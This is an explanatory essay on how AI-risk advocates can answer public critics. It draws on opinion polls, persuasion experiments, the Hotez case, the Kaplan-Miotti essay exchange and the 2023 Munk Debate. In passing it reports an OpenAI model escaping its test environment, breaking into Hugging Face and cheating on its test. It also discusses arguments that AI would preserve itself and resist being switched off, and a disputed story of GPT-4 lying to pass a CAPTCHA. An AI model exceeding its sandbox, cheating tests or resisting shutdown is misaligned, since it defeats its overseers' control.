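# Answering critics of AI risk in public: formats, arguments and evidence on persuasion

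## Who criticises claims of AI risk, and who is listening

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, or leaves humanity with a permanent and severe loss of control over its own future. Researchers discussed it among themselves for two decades, and since 2023 the discussion has spread to newspapers, podcasts and parliaments. Advocates argue in public that advanced AI poses a catastrophic or extinction risk. They include campaigners, some of the most cited living computer scientists and the heads of several AI companies. Critics are people with a public platform who reject or discount the claim, whether or not they work on AI. Most exchanges between the two groups also have onlookers, who watch or read without taking part.

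### The claim

AI companies are trying to build systems that match human reasoning in most areas, and some hope to go on to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. People who warn of AI risk argue that nobody knows how to give such a system exactly the goals its makers intend, and that a system with somewhat different goals would have reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering. If it were capable enough, they argue, people would lose control of it and might all die, even if it bore them no malice. The magazine New Humanist calls the two parts of this argument by their usual names, misalignment and instrumental convergence. Misalignment is the gap between the system's goals and ours. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. For example, a machine built to prove theorems and one built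 to make money would both do better with more computers and worse if somebody switched them off.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, makes one of the strongest claims of AI risk. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that rushing to build systems smarter than humans will very likely cause human extinction, because technical understanding is far below what aligning them requires. The claim is about future systems, and people who make it need not dislike the technology. MIRI adds in a footnote that it would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

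P(doom), a term that began half as a joke, is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. New Humanist collects several estimates. The median in a 2023 survey of AI experts was 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment within a hundred years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies current systems, gives 10% within thirty years if governments do not regulate AI strongly. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives 10 to 25% for things going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gives no range and says that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies. These figures are not directly comparable, because they differ in time span, conditions and what counts as doom. But someone can think catastrophe unlikely, at 5 or 10%, and still be among the people raising the alarm, which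 matters when reading opinion polls.

### The critics

Some of the best-known critics are AI scientists who dispute the reasons given for expecting AI to become dangerous. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, puts p(doom) below the odds of an asteroid strike, according to New Humanist, and has called "BS" on the whole debate. In *Scientific American* in 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself bring a drive to dominate, and that evolution gave humans this drive but machines will lack it unless people build it in. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in a 2019 *New York Times* essay that a machine that surpassed us in general intelligence would have the common sense to see when it was pursuing a goal absurdly, because in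 the minds we know, intelligence is bound up with goals, values and a sense of context.

LeCun and Mitchell argued the sceptical side together at the 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto, but for different reasons. LeCun treats intelligence and motive as separate, while Mitchell doubts that they can be separated so cleanly. An advocate can reply to LeCun by explaining instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine could be dangerous without a drive to dominate if it had a goal and met obstacles to it. That explanation does little for somebody persuaded by Mitchell, who would want to know why such an intelligent system would have a foolish goal in the first place.

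Public intellectuals and columnists from other fields also criticise claims of AI risk, and they reach readers who do not follow AI. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker is the most prominent. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that people who fear superintelligence confuse being smart with wanting power, and that engineers make technologies safe by testing and correcting them as they go.

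Investors and officials more often object to the consequences of alarm about AI. New Humanist names the investor Peter Thiel as one of the first to warn that fear-driven overregulation could do more harm than good. The magazine grants that his stakes in AI companies make him easy to dismiss, but it takes the worry seriously because frightened democracies have suspended freedoms before. President Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence in September 2026, Trump rejected it for a different reason, saying that America should lead the AI race. Someone who reasons that way could accept the whole extinction argument and still oppose a ban, so a better explanation of misalignment may not resolve the disagreement.

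The scholars in the remaining group put present harms first, such as biased decisions about jobs or policing, the treatment of workers and damage to the environment. Their objections became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects these scholars' replies. Their best-known objection is that talk of extinction distracts regulators and funders from harms already under way. They also object to the extinction claim itself, saying that advocates do not describe how AI would cause extinction, assign probabilities without evidence, and rely on a faulty comparison with nuclear weapons.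 And they doubt that a small, wealthy and mostly male group is well placed to speak for humanity's interests.

Bristow and colleagues call the picture of an "ethics" camp facing a "safety" camp a caricature, and describe it only because people in the debate act on it. Many researchers hold parts of both views, and both supposed camps distrust the companies and support many of the same rules. They think one difference close to the root of the dispute is how likely people consider it that AI will escape human control. Researchers concerned with extinction generally think uncontrollable agents will eventually be possible, while those concerned with present harms think the chance of this is negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. So in this group, unlike among the officials, differing estimates of that probability explain much of the disagreement.

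### Moving the critic and moving the onlookers

An advocate who answers LeCun on a stage is addressing both him and the audience. LeCun has held his position in public for years, has heard the arguments, and would damage his reputation by abandoning it. Many in the audience have never heard either side at length and have nothing to retract, so the advocate may persuade some of them without changing LeCun's mind. A long private conversation, on the other hand, can shift a critic on one point without any onlooker learning of it. Researchers can judge whether a critic has moved from what he says afterwards, but to measure change in an audience they have to ask the same people the same question before and after, and most exchanges include no such survey.

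The two aims are connected. MIRI thought public statements by Hinton and Bengio, scientists who had not campaigned on the subject before, were pivotal in making extinction a respectable topic in 2023. Bristow and colleagues borrow the term "surprising validators" for people whose mixed positions help one group make sense of another. A critic who publicly concedes a point could presumably do the same, though this is a guess about how audiences respond.

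Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000. For most of its history it paid little attention to the general public and mainly addressed people who might do relevant technical work. By the end of 2020 its leaders judged that their main research push had largely failed. After ChatGPT was released, their warnings met a warmer reception than they expected. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless* in February 2023, and in March he wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. He also gave a TED talk. Hundreds of scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that year, the majority leader, Chuck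 Schumer, opened by asking those present for their p(doom).

MIRI responded by putting policy and communications ahead of research. One colleague there, Lisa Thiergart, wrote in a footnote that she disagreed and expected more from technical arguments aimed at government advisers, regulators and decision makers at AI labs than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public. The disagreement over which audience matters continues.

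Other advocates did the same. New Humanist describes them using podcasts, debate shows and YouTube channels to make a risk that sounds like science fiction seem credible, and Bengio told the magazine that public awareness is among the most important factors in managing the risk. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By September 2026 the argument had reached party politics. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports on a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington that month, with Sanders and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon as the headline speakers.

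### How many onlookers reject the claim

Before those September events, between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the American magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 US registered voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both and about 4% who named AI without saying extinction was likely.

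The 27% figure means that at most 73% of voters reject the claim. The true share is probably well below that, because a voter who shares Hinton's estimate of 10%, or the median expert's 5%, would not call extinction likely. Surveys that worded the question differently help to show how far below. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern, and Politico's survey, which The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) summarises, offered grades of risk. ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked which of several risks were high, and YouGov asked about technology in general.

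| Survey | Whom it asked | Took the risk seriously | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 3,008 registered voters, May–June 2026 | 27%: extinction from AI is likely | 73% did not say "likely" |
| The Blaze (Politico) | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | 63%: at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 37% chose none of those answers |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, results of 30 September 2026 | 73%: very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 25% not so concerned or not concerned at all |
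| The Pulse of NH (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | US adults, 9–13 October 2026 | 33%: high risk of human extinction | 67% did not say "high" |
| YouGov | Americans | 41%: concerned that some technology will end the human race | 45% not very or not at all concerned |

The share who take the risk seriously runs from 27% to 73%, and most of that spread probably comes from the wording, since it is easier to say you are "somewhat concerned" than to call a risk "likely" or "high". The dates differ too, and Quinnipiac interviewed people after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, so some of the gap may be real change. The firmest rejection in the table's surveys comes from the 11% who told Quinnipiac they were not concerned at all and the 19% who told YouGov the same about technology of any kind. Adding the mildly unconcerned brings the totals to 25% and 45%. Concern is an imperfect measure of belief, since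 a fatalist may accept the claim without worrying. Still, in these surveys people who dismiss the danger outright are a minority of Americans, so critics who do so represent fewer people than their prominence suggests.

However, the large numbers overstate how much the public agrees with advocates. When the Quinnipiac survey asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Only the second resembles the mechanism that MIRI describes. Worried people also don't necessarily want what MIRI wants. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the country had to develop it faster than China.

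Salience, how highly people rank an issue among the problems they care about, is lower still. The Argument's headline that these voters "don't care" overstates this, because a question about their top two issues makes them choose between extinction and concerns such as rent and hospital bills. Even so, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a survey from the eve of the November elections in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. He compares it with abortion, where polls understated the reaction until the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

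Opinion has also begun to divide by politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. In the later survey the figures were 61% and 44%. In the ABC, *Post* and Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, although Politico's survey found that 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. An advocate who answers a conservative critic may therefore face a more sceptical public than the national averages suggest. People who choose to watch a two-hour debate about AI are a narrower group still, and no national sample represents them.

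## Deciding whether to answer, and finding what is disputed

An advocate who reads a column dismissing AI risk, or is invited to debate its author, has to decide whether to reply. Silence leaves the claim unchallenged, but a reply can bring it to people who would never have heard it. Anyone who replies also needs to know which part of the argument the critic rejects, because answering a different objection won't resolve the disagreement. Most of the evidence on whether to reply comes from public health, where officials have had to deal with anti-vaccine campaigners.

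### Whether to reply

In 2016, the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO) developed advice for health authority spokespeople on responding to vaccine deniers in public. WHO's *How to respond to vocal vaccine deniers in public* (2021) draws on research in persuasion, public health and risk communication. It defines vocal vaccine deniers as people who reject vaccination whatever the evidence and say so publicly. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia summarises one of its main rules as treating the public, not the denier, as the audience. The speaker will not change the denier's mind, and trying to can worry listeners who had no doubts before. CANVax (2019), a Canadian resource on vaccination, emphasises deciding if, when, why and how to respond before replying, and warns that a rash or poorly prepared response may backfire.

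This advice assumes that one side has the evidence, which an advocate cannot take for granted in the debate over AI risk. Scientists broadly agree that vaccines are beneficial, but AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, and some of the best-known critics are experts in the field. Calling LeCun a "denier" would assume he is wrong, which is what the exchange is supposed to examine. The evidence on how onlookers react to answered and unanswered claims may still apply.

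Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, ran three laboratory experiments with 887 participants, nearly all students at German universities. Participants read about an invented disease, dysomeria, and a vaccine that health authorities recommended against it. They then watched a mock television discussion in which a denier questioned the vaccine's safety and the authorities' honesty. Some saw a speaker rebut the denier, and others saw the vaccine's defenders stay silent. Before and after watching, participants rated the vaccine and said how likely they would be to get it.

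The researchers looked for ways to correct false balance, the impression that two positions have equal support because a programme gives them equal room. One was to have five defenders face one denier, instead of three defenders facing three deniers. Another was forewarning, which means telling an audience beforehand that it will meet a misleading argument. Here it was a short text that explained false balance in general, without indicating whether the coming discussion was an example. The control group read a text about data protection.

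The first experiment had 101 participants and tested only outnumbering and rebuttal. The second and third, with 390 and 396 participants, added the forewarning. In the first two experiments, one person spoke for each side, regardless of how many people were on it. In the third, everybody spoke, and the researchers divided the same arguments among them. The table gives partial eta squared for the two larger experiments. This is roughly the share of the variation in how much people changed that a factor explains, after removing what the other factors explain.

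| Outcome (second experiment, third experiment) | A speaker rebutted the denier | Viewers read the forewarning | Defenders outnumbered the denier 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the vaccine | 5.9%, 11.6% | 1.9%, 0.3% (not significant) | 0.1%, 0.5% (neither significant) |
| Intention to get it | 7.8%, 12.9% | 3.7%, 1.8% | under 0.1%, 0.6% (neither significant) |
| Confidence in its safety and in the authorities | 10.8%, 15.4% | 2.7%, 2.2% | 0.4%, 0.2% (neither significant) |

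Watching the discussion lowered people's opinion of the vaccine in all three experiments. Outnumbering the denier did not help. In the first experiment it seemed to help when somebody also rebutted the denier, but the two larger experiments did not replicate this. Forewarning helped whether or not anybody rebutted the denier. But the rebuttal explained at least twice as much of the variation as forewarning on every measure, and about seven times as much on some, so forewarning is a useful supplement to a rebuttal but a poor replacement for it. The researchers preregistered their forewarning hypothesis only for the third experiment, where the effect on general attitudes was not significant. They did not test how long the protection lasted.

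*A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* (Betsch, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) lists these three experiments among nine in which rebuttals reduced a denier's influence, whether the rebuttals stated the facts or exposed the denier's technique. Philipp Schmid led the three experiments and co-wrote the WHO guidance, so they are not an independent check on its advice.

The experiments do not settle whether to accept an invitation. Every participant saw the denier speak, so the experiments compared answering with staying silent, whereas an advocate who declines a debate may prevent the event altogether. The researchers also described the rebuttals as only reducing the damage. The findings therefore support replying when the claim will reach the audience anyway, but they give much weaker support for joining an event that would not happen without the advocate.

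An honest forewarning would also be harder to write for a debate about AI. The writer could warn that a two-against-two debate does not show how many experts hold each view, but could not claim that experts agree. A critic could use the same warning to argue that debates make the fear of extinction look more widespread than it is.

Replies can also come from the audience. Till, Niederkrotenthaler and Naderer (2025), in *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, randomly assigned 470 adults from German-speaking countries to five groups. Four groups watched about four minutes of a YouTube video in which an influencer claimed that science rests on lies. Three of them then read eight comments, four praising the video and four opposing it. Depending on the group, the opposing comments attacked the influencer, gave facts, or did some of each. The fourth group saw no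 comments, and a control group watched a video about polishing shoes.

The comments did not change trust in scientists, support for research spending, interest in science, belief in science or belief in conspiracies. Readers did rate the factual comments as more trustworthy than the attacks, by 3.28 to 2.78 on a five-point scale. The video persuaded almost nobody, so the comments had little to counteract, and the trial is weak evidence about replies to a persuasive video. Half the participants had a degree, and their average interest in science was about 80 out of 100. Even the group that saw no comments rated the influencer's trustworthiness at 1.64 out of 5, against 3.98 for the man polishing shoes. Similarly, an advocate probably does not need to answer a critic whose claims onlookers already find absurd.

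### The case of Peter Hotez

In June 2023 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then a Democratic presidential candidate, went on Joe Rogan's podcast and repeated his claim that routine vaccinations cause autism. Peter Hotez, who helped develop a low-cost Covid vaccine, criticised the episode on Twitter. Within hours, Rogan offered to give $100,000 to a charity of Hotez's choice if he would debate Kennedy on the show with no time limit (Science-Based Medicine, 2023). Others added money until the offer reached $2 million (AMA, *Dr. Peter Hotez on the anti-science movement*). Hotez refused to debate Kennedy but said he was willing to talk to Rogan alone.

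He gave his reasons in an MSNBC interview that NTD quotes. He said scientists settle questions by writing papers and "don't typically do debates", apart from the occasional one about evolution and creationism. He also did not want to turn the podcast into the Jerry Springer show, an American talk show famous for its fights. The broadcaster Mehdi Hasan compared the proposal to a historian of the Second World War debating a Holocaust denier, and said debates between experts and cranks can only elevate the cranks.

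The Daily Beast column that reports Hasan's remark argues that Hotez should accept. The investor Bill Ackman agreed. Fortune (2023) reported that he told his followers he had lost faith in conventional wisdom and that only a public debate would reveal the truth. Elon Musk said Hotez was afraid of a debate. Someone who is sure Kennedy is wrong could still support a debate, thinking that people who distrust health authorities will only believe a scientist who faces him in person, and will take a refusal as a sign that the scientist has no answer.

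The worry about giving Kennedy a platform was weaker here than usual, because Rogan's listeners had already heard him without a rebuttal. Evidence from Schmid and colleagues suggests that an answer helps most in that situation. But the denier in their study delivered two short messages that the other speaker had prepared for. In a debate without a time limit, Kennedy could have raised far more claims than anyone could check while talking, in front of a host who had issued the challenge on his behalf. Hotez's offer to appear alone was an alternative to debating or staying silent, and it would have reached the same listeners while avoiding most of this problem.

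Refusing also harmed Hotez. WBUR's *Nobel Prize-nominated infectious disease doc targeted by anti-vaccine groups after refusing debate* (2023) describes harassment, threats and public confrontations. Nobody involved measured whether Rogan's listeners thought less of vaccines, or of Hotez, after he declined, so the case is better evidence of how each choice can harm the speaker than of how it affects the audience.

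In arguments about AI, advocates often ask for the debate and critics decline, as Pinker has. An advocate who thinks Hotez was right to refuse should expect critics to give the same reasons, and can't fairly treat their refusal as proof that they have no answer.

Replying also takes time and patience. *Do Not Start Arguments You Cannot Finish*, a blog post by someone who works in technical AI safety, says that after about five years its author is so tired of the same conversation that they avoid having it with strangers. The author cites a rule that an argument needs four levels, which are a claim, a critique, a reply to the critique and a response to that reply. Someone who makes a bold claim and ignores the responses stops at the second level. The post suggests that people owe more replies if they ask others to spend money or resources, and fewer if someone else can make the case equally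 well. This is one person's opinion, but it fits advocates who ask governments to halt an industry, and they should expect to answer questions for a long time.

### Where people leave the argument

After deciding to reply, an advocate needs to find the crux, the belief that would change the critic's conclusion if it changed. Critics don't always state it. The public's objections are a useful starting point, since onlookers may share one that the critic never mentions.

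In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by scientists and AI company heads. In a Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a follow-up survey, in which Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 people recruited online whether they agreed and why, then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. One person could give several reasons.

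| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | What the person disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% | How AI ranks against other risks |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | The worst outcome, though some expect lesser harms |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | The timing |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | Loss of control |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | The balance of good and harm, or the gloomy tone |
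| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | Whether a system without feelings or awareness could be dangerous |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Where the belief comes from |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | The means of doing harm |

People can give the most common reason and still accept that AI is risky. Many respondents objected to the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and others thought climate change was more urgent. They could still support rules for AI, so an advocate who responds by explaining misalignment has misread the objection. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43.3% gave this reason, compared with 27.8% of older ones. The group had not planned this age comparison in advance and wants a larger sample to confirm it.

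Respondents who said "not yet" often seemed to think this settled the matter, without explaining why people should not prepare for a danger before it arrives. One pointed out that Siri could not take dictation reliably. Rethink Priorities suggests that advocates could argue for early preparation without claiming that dangerous AI is close. The answers date from 2023, and this objection depends on what AI can do, so the share of people who raise it may have changed a lot since then. The sample was also not weighted to match the population. The reasons people write down may also differ from the ones behind their opinions, so answering a stated reason might not change the opinion.

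Liron Shapira, who hosts the show *Doom Debates*, has drawn up a much longer list of objections, which he calls the Doom Train. Each stop is a claim that would let a passenger get off before concluding that p(doom) is high. Shapira (2026) published the list with a recording from Manifest, a gathering of forecasters and AI researchers, where his producer took the audience through the stops and asked who would get off at each.

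People can leave at eleven main stops. They may think that human-level AI is not coming soon, that AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence, or that it will not be a physical threat. They may believe that greater intelligence brings moral goodness, that developers have a safe process, or that capabilities will rise slowly enough to manage. Further along, they may think that AI will not try to conquer anything, that aligning superintelligence is a solvable problem, that peace will follow once somebody solves it, or that even an unaligned superintelligence would spare us. The last stop is that "doomerism" is bad epistemology, a poor way of forming beliefs. Most stops include several more specific claims, such as "we can just disconnect an AI's power".

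LeCun and Mitchell were on the same side at the Munk Debate, but their objections match different claims in Shapira's list. LeCun's argument about the drive to dominate belongs with the claim that AI will not try to conquer anything, while Mitchell's argument about common sense is closer to the claim about moral goodness. The speakers at that debate often talked past each other. Shapira also lists claims for people who accept that p(doom) is high but want to go ahead anyway, for example because China will build superintelligence regardless. Officials who reject a ban because America must lead the race may belong in this group.

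The most common reason in Rethink Priorities' survey, that other problems matter more, is not among the eleven main stops on Shapira's list. Shapira made the list for arguments about whether doom is likely, and a person can agree that doom is fairly likely and still think another problem matters more. An advocate who uses only this list could miss that objection.

It also describes people as either staying on or getting off, but many have partial doubts at several stops. Suppose somebody thinks catastrophe requires seven steps, and gives each a 70% chance if the earlier ones hold. Their p(doom) is 0.7 to the seventh power, or about 8%, even though they think every step is likely. No single stop is their crux, since persuading them completely on one step would raise the figure only to about 12%. A critic might say that this is the right way to treat a long argument. An advocate might reply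 that the steps are not all necessary, since there may be several routes to catastrophe.

The list is an advocate's version of what critics think. It puts weak objections, such as aligning AI by means of the blockchain, next to serious ones from economics about why stronger parties still trade with weaker ones. Critics may not recognise their views in a one-line summary. It is safer to guess a critic's view from the list and then ask them whether the guess is right.

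### Sorting the claims in one essay

Published criticism usually mixes several kinds of claim, which need different answers. In June 2026 the magazine Persuasion published *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* by Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI. Miotti (2026) argued that nobody knows how to control superintelligence and that governments could enforce a ban on developing it by tracking chips and data centres. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, replied in the same magazine with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*.

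Some of Kaplan's claims are factual, so evidence can bear on them. He writes that computers have no goals beyond their instructions, and that users can now inspect the "internal deliberations" of chatbots by reading the reasoning they display. Miotti, by contrast, writes that even developers cannot see how their systems work inside. An advocate could ask Kaplan whether the displayed reasoning is the process that produces the answer, and what experiment would show it. That would be more useful than arguing about whether AI is transparent in general.

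Kaplan supports his claim about goals with an incident reported the day before his essay appeared, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Kaplan writes that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against this behaviour and told the program to attempt advanced attacks. The program used flaws in both companies' systems to cheat on the test, then finished its task and reported its results, which Kaplan takes as evidence that it had no goals of its own. An advocate could accept all of this and still disagree about what follows, because under instrumental convergence a system can become dangerous while pursuing the task people gave it, and this program broke into another company as a means to its task. So the useful question to ask Kaplan is whether an AI needs goals of its own to be dangerous.

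Kaplan also expects AI to follow general rules of thumb. He argues that runaway self-improvement is impossible because nearly all processes reach a point where no further improvement is possible, as a web browser cannot fetch a page before you ask for it. The rule is reasonable, but it doesn't establish where the limit is. A process could go far past human ability before it stops improving. The best answer to a rule of thumb is usually to grant that it often holds and ask whether it settles the question. Kaplan similarly replaces "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and finds the second more plausible. But a technology could be more likely to help than to harm and still carry a risk that people would want to reduce, just as we wear seat belts even though most car journeys end safely.

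He makes fewer claims about motives. He says it is in Anthropic's interest to enjoy the publicity about its Mythos model's hacking skills before it sells shares to the public, and he traces the fear of superintelligence to science fiction. Companies do gain from seeming powerful, which is a good reason to check what they say about their products. But this doesn't show that the danger is unreal, and it hardly applies to Miotti, whose organisation wants to stop those companies from building superintelligence. An advocate can concede the point about Anthropic in one sentence.

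The remaining claims are about policy. Kaplan argues that a ban is unworkable because no clear test separates superintelligence from current systems, and because a data centre seen from space might be streaming films. He would rather regulate uses of AI. He also warns that a ban would give up benefits such as self-driving cars and faster medical research. But these benefits come from current AI, which Miotti does not propose to ban, so they count against his proposal only if Kaplan is right that no clear test exists. Miotti describes superintelligence as far more capable than humans, fully autonomous and able to overpower national security institutions. An inspector couldn't use that description as a test, so the lack of one is probably Kaplan's strongest objection. Kaplan leaves out Miotti's argument about enforcement, which is that only a few companies can make advanced chips and governments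 could monitor them.

Kaplan's claim that intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty, doesn't fit any of these groups, because it is about what a word means. A reader objected in the comments that AI is getting better at many tasks whatever we call it. An advocate can avoid the argument by dropping the word "intelligence" and saying which abilities would be dangerous.

It also helps to compare the critic's summary with the original. Kaplan spends much of his essay on machines that improve themselves without limit, but Miotti's article makes only the more modest claim that companies are taking humans out of AI development. An advocate defending Miotti could point this out and save several paragraphs, though one defending the stronger claim would still have to answer Kaplan.

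Kaplan also agrees with Miotti that AI can be dangerous, and he wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve the most powerful systems. A natural question for him is whether he would support a ban if he became convinced that AI could develop its own goals. If he would, the factual claim about goals is his crux. If he would still say that nobody can define what to ban, the advocate should talk about definitions and enforcement.

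### Five questions to ask about a format

The same advocate and critic can have a very different exchange on a podcast, on a stage or in print, so it helps to ask who controls the time and the topic before agreeing to a format. A host who can extend the conversation or change the subject has a lot of influence over which claims get an answer. The debate proposed to Hotez had no time limit, which favours whoever can make claims faster than the other person can check them. If the main disagreement is narrow, such as whether anyone can define superintelligence for a treaty, the advocate can ask the organiser to make that the subject.

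It also matters whether anybody can check errors. Readers can compare Kaplan's essay with Miotti's in a few minutes because both are in print. A listener can't do this during a live debate, and may remember a false number more clearly than the correction. A moderator who knows the subject, a shared list of sources or a promise to publish corrections would each help, and an advocate can ask for them in advance.

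The advocate should also ask who is watching and what they already think. Till and colleagues' viewers had so little sympathy for the video that replies had nothing to correct, while Schmid and colleagues' students had just heard of the disease and their views shifted easily. A reply may help a new audience more, but it may also do more harm by introducing them to the critic's case. If most of the audience has never heard of the critic, it might be better to reply on another channel without naming him.

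Preparing to answer a critic takes time that could go to other work, and public exchanges can bring abuse, which Hotez received even though he refused to take part. An invitation may also raise the critic's standing. These drawbacks are smaller if a colleague who is less tired, or who knows the disputed point better, can take the advocate's place.

A final consideration is what record the exchange will leave. A full transcript lets people quote both sides accurately, but a two-hour conversation may survive mainly as a thirty-second clip that somebody else chose. An advocate can ask for the right to publish the whole recording. Written claims also remain available after newer evidence makes them outdated, so it helps to give the date of any evidence about what AI can do and to add a correction when that evidence changes.

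## Live debates

In a formal debate, two sides argue over a resolution, and the audience often votes before and after. The best-known one on AI risk took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023 as part of the Munk Debates, a series run by the Canadian Aurea Foundation.

### The Munk Debate

The resolution was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. Tegmark is an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter asking for a pause three months earlier. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the 22 June event sold out Roy Thomson Hall. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements.

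The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four speakers shortly before the debate. The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site where he is executive director, published the interviews, which give each person's case without interruptions from the other side.

Tegmark described three ways in which AI could wipe people out. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that does not match ours, as people have driven species extinct while cutting down forests for money. Somebody might order a perfectly obedient system to kill as many people as possible. Or companies, armies and governments that let AI make decisions might outcompete those that don't, until humans are no longer in control or economically useful. He thought this last possibility was the most obvious but the least discussed.

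Bengio mainly argued that once many people can easily get AI smarter than us, somebody will almost certainly give it harmful instructions, out of malice or misunderstanding. He also used the instrumental convergence argument, stressing that nearly any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself. He said he had changed his mind about the danger only recently, because of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

LeCun presented safety as an engineering problem. He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe before anyone has designed it is like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930. He said engineers would start with weak systems that they could switch off, improve them gradually, and give them no desire to dominate. If they couldn't make the systems safe, they would stop, as people gave up on nuclear-powered cars. He agreed that chatbots like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe", but he expected more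 controllable designs to replace them within five years (by mid-2028). He had a design in mind, though he admitted that nobody had built it or knew whether it would work.

Mitchell argued that current systems do not want anything, and that people imagine intentions in them because the systems use language. Her example was a widely reported story that GPT-4 had hired a worker and lied to him to pass a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out bots. She had looked into the story and said that a person had prompted the model at each step and done all the typing, and that the model had no access to the web. She also argued that institutions and technologies give society layers of protection against sudden shocks.

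Griffiths asked all four which of the other side's arguments they found most credible. Mitchell chose misuse by bad actors, the danger Bengio put first, though she doubted that AI would give such people a uniquely powerful means of destruction. She and Bengio could have had a useful debate just on what AI would let a malicious group do that the group can't already do. But the resolution was about existential threats in general, so that question had to share the time with every other disagreement.

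### The audience vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it. When Griffiths asked whether they might change their minds, 92% said yes. The side that gains votes wins a Munk Debate even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

Karl von Wendt, who does outreach on AI risk and sides with the advocates, wrote about the result in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The closing result he saw in the video differed from the one a reader later copied from the organisers' page.

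| Result | For the resolution | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Opening vote | 67% | 33% |
| Closing result in the video | 61% | 39% |
| Organisers' final tally | 64% | 36% |

The official tally is 64% to 36%, which Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records as a three-point swing and a win for the opponents. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog report from the following week, gives the gain as 4%. Rounding could explain the difference. If support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, for example, the loss would be 3.8 points, which rounds to four, but the rounded percentages, 67% and 64%, are three points apart.

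A more serious problem than rounding is that the voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email, and nobody outside knows how many did. If the critics' supporters were slightly more likely to reply, the result would have shifted without anyone changing their mind. For example, if everybody voted as before, but half of the people who had opposed the resolution replied and only 44% of those who had supported it, the result would be 64% to 36%, exactly the official tally. The swing is also small enough to be noise.

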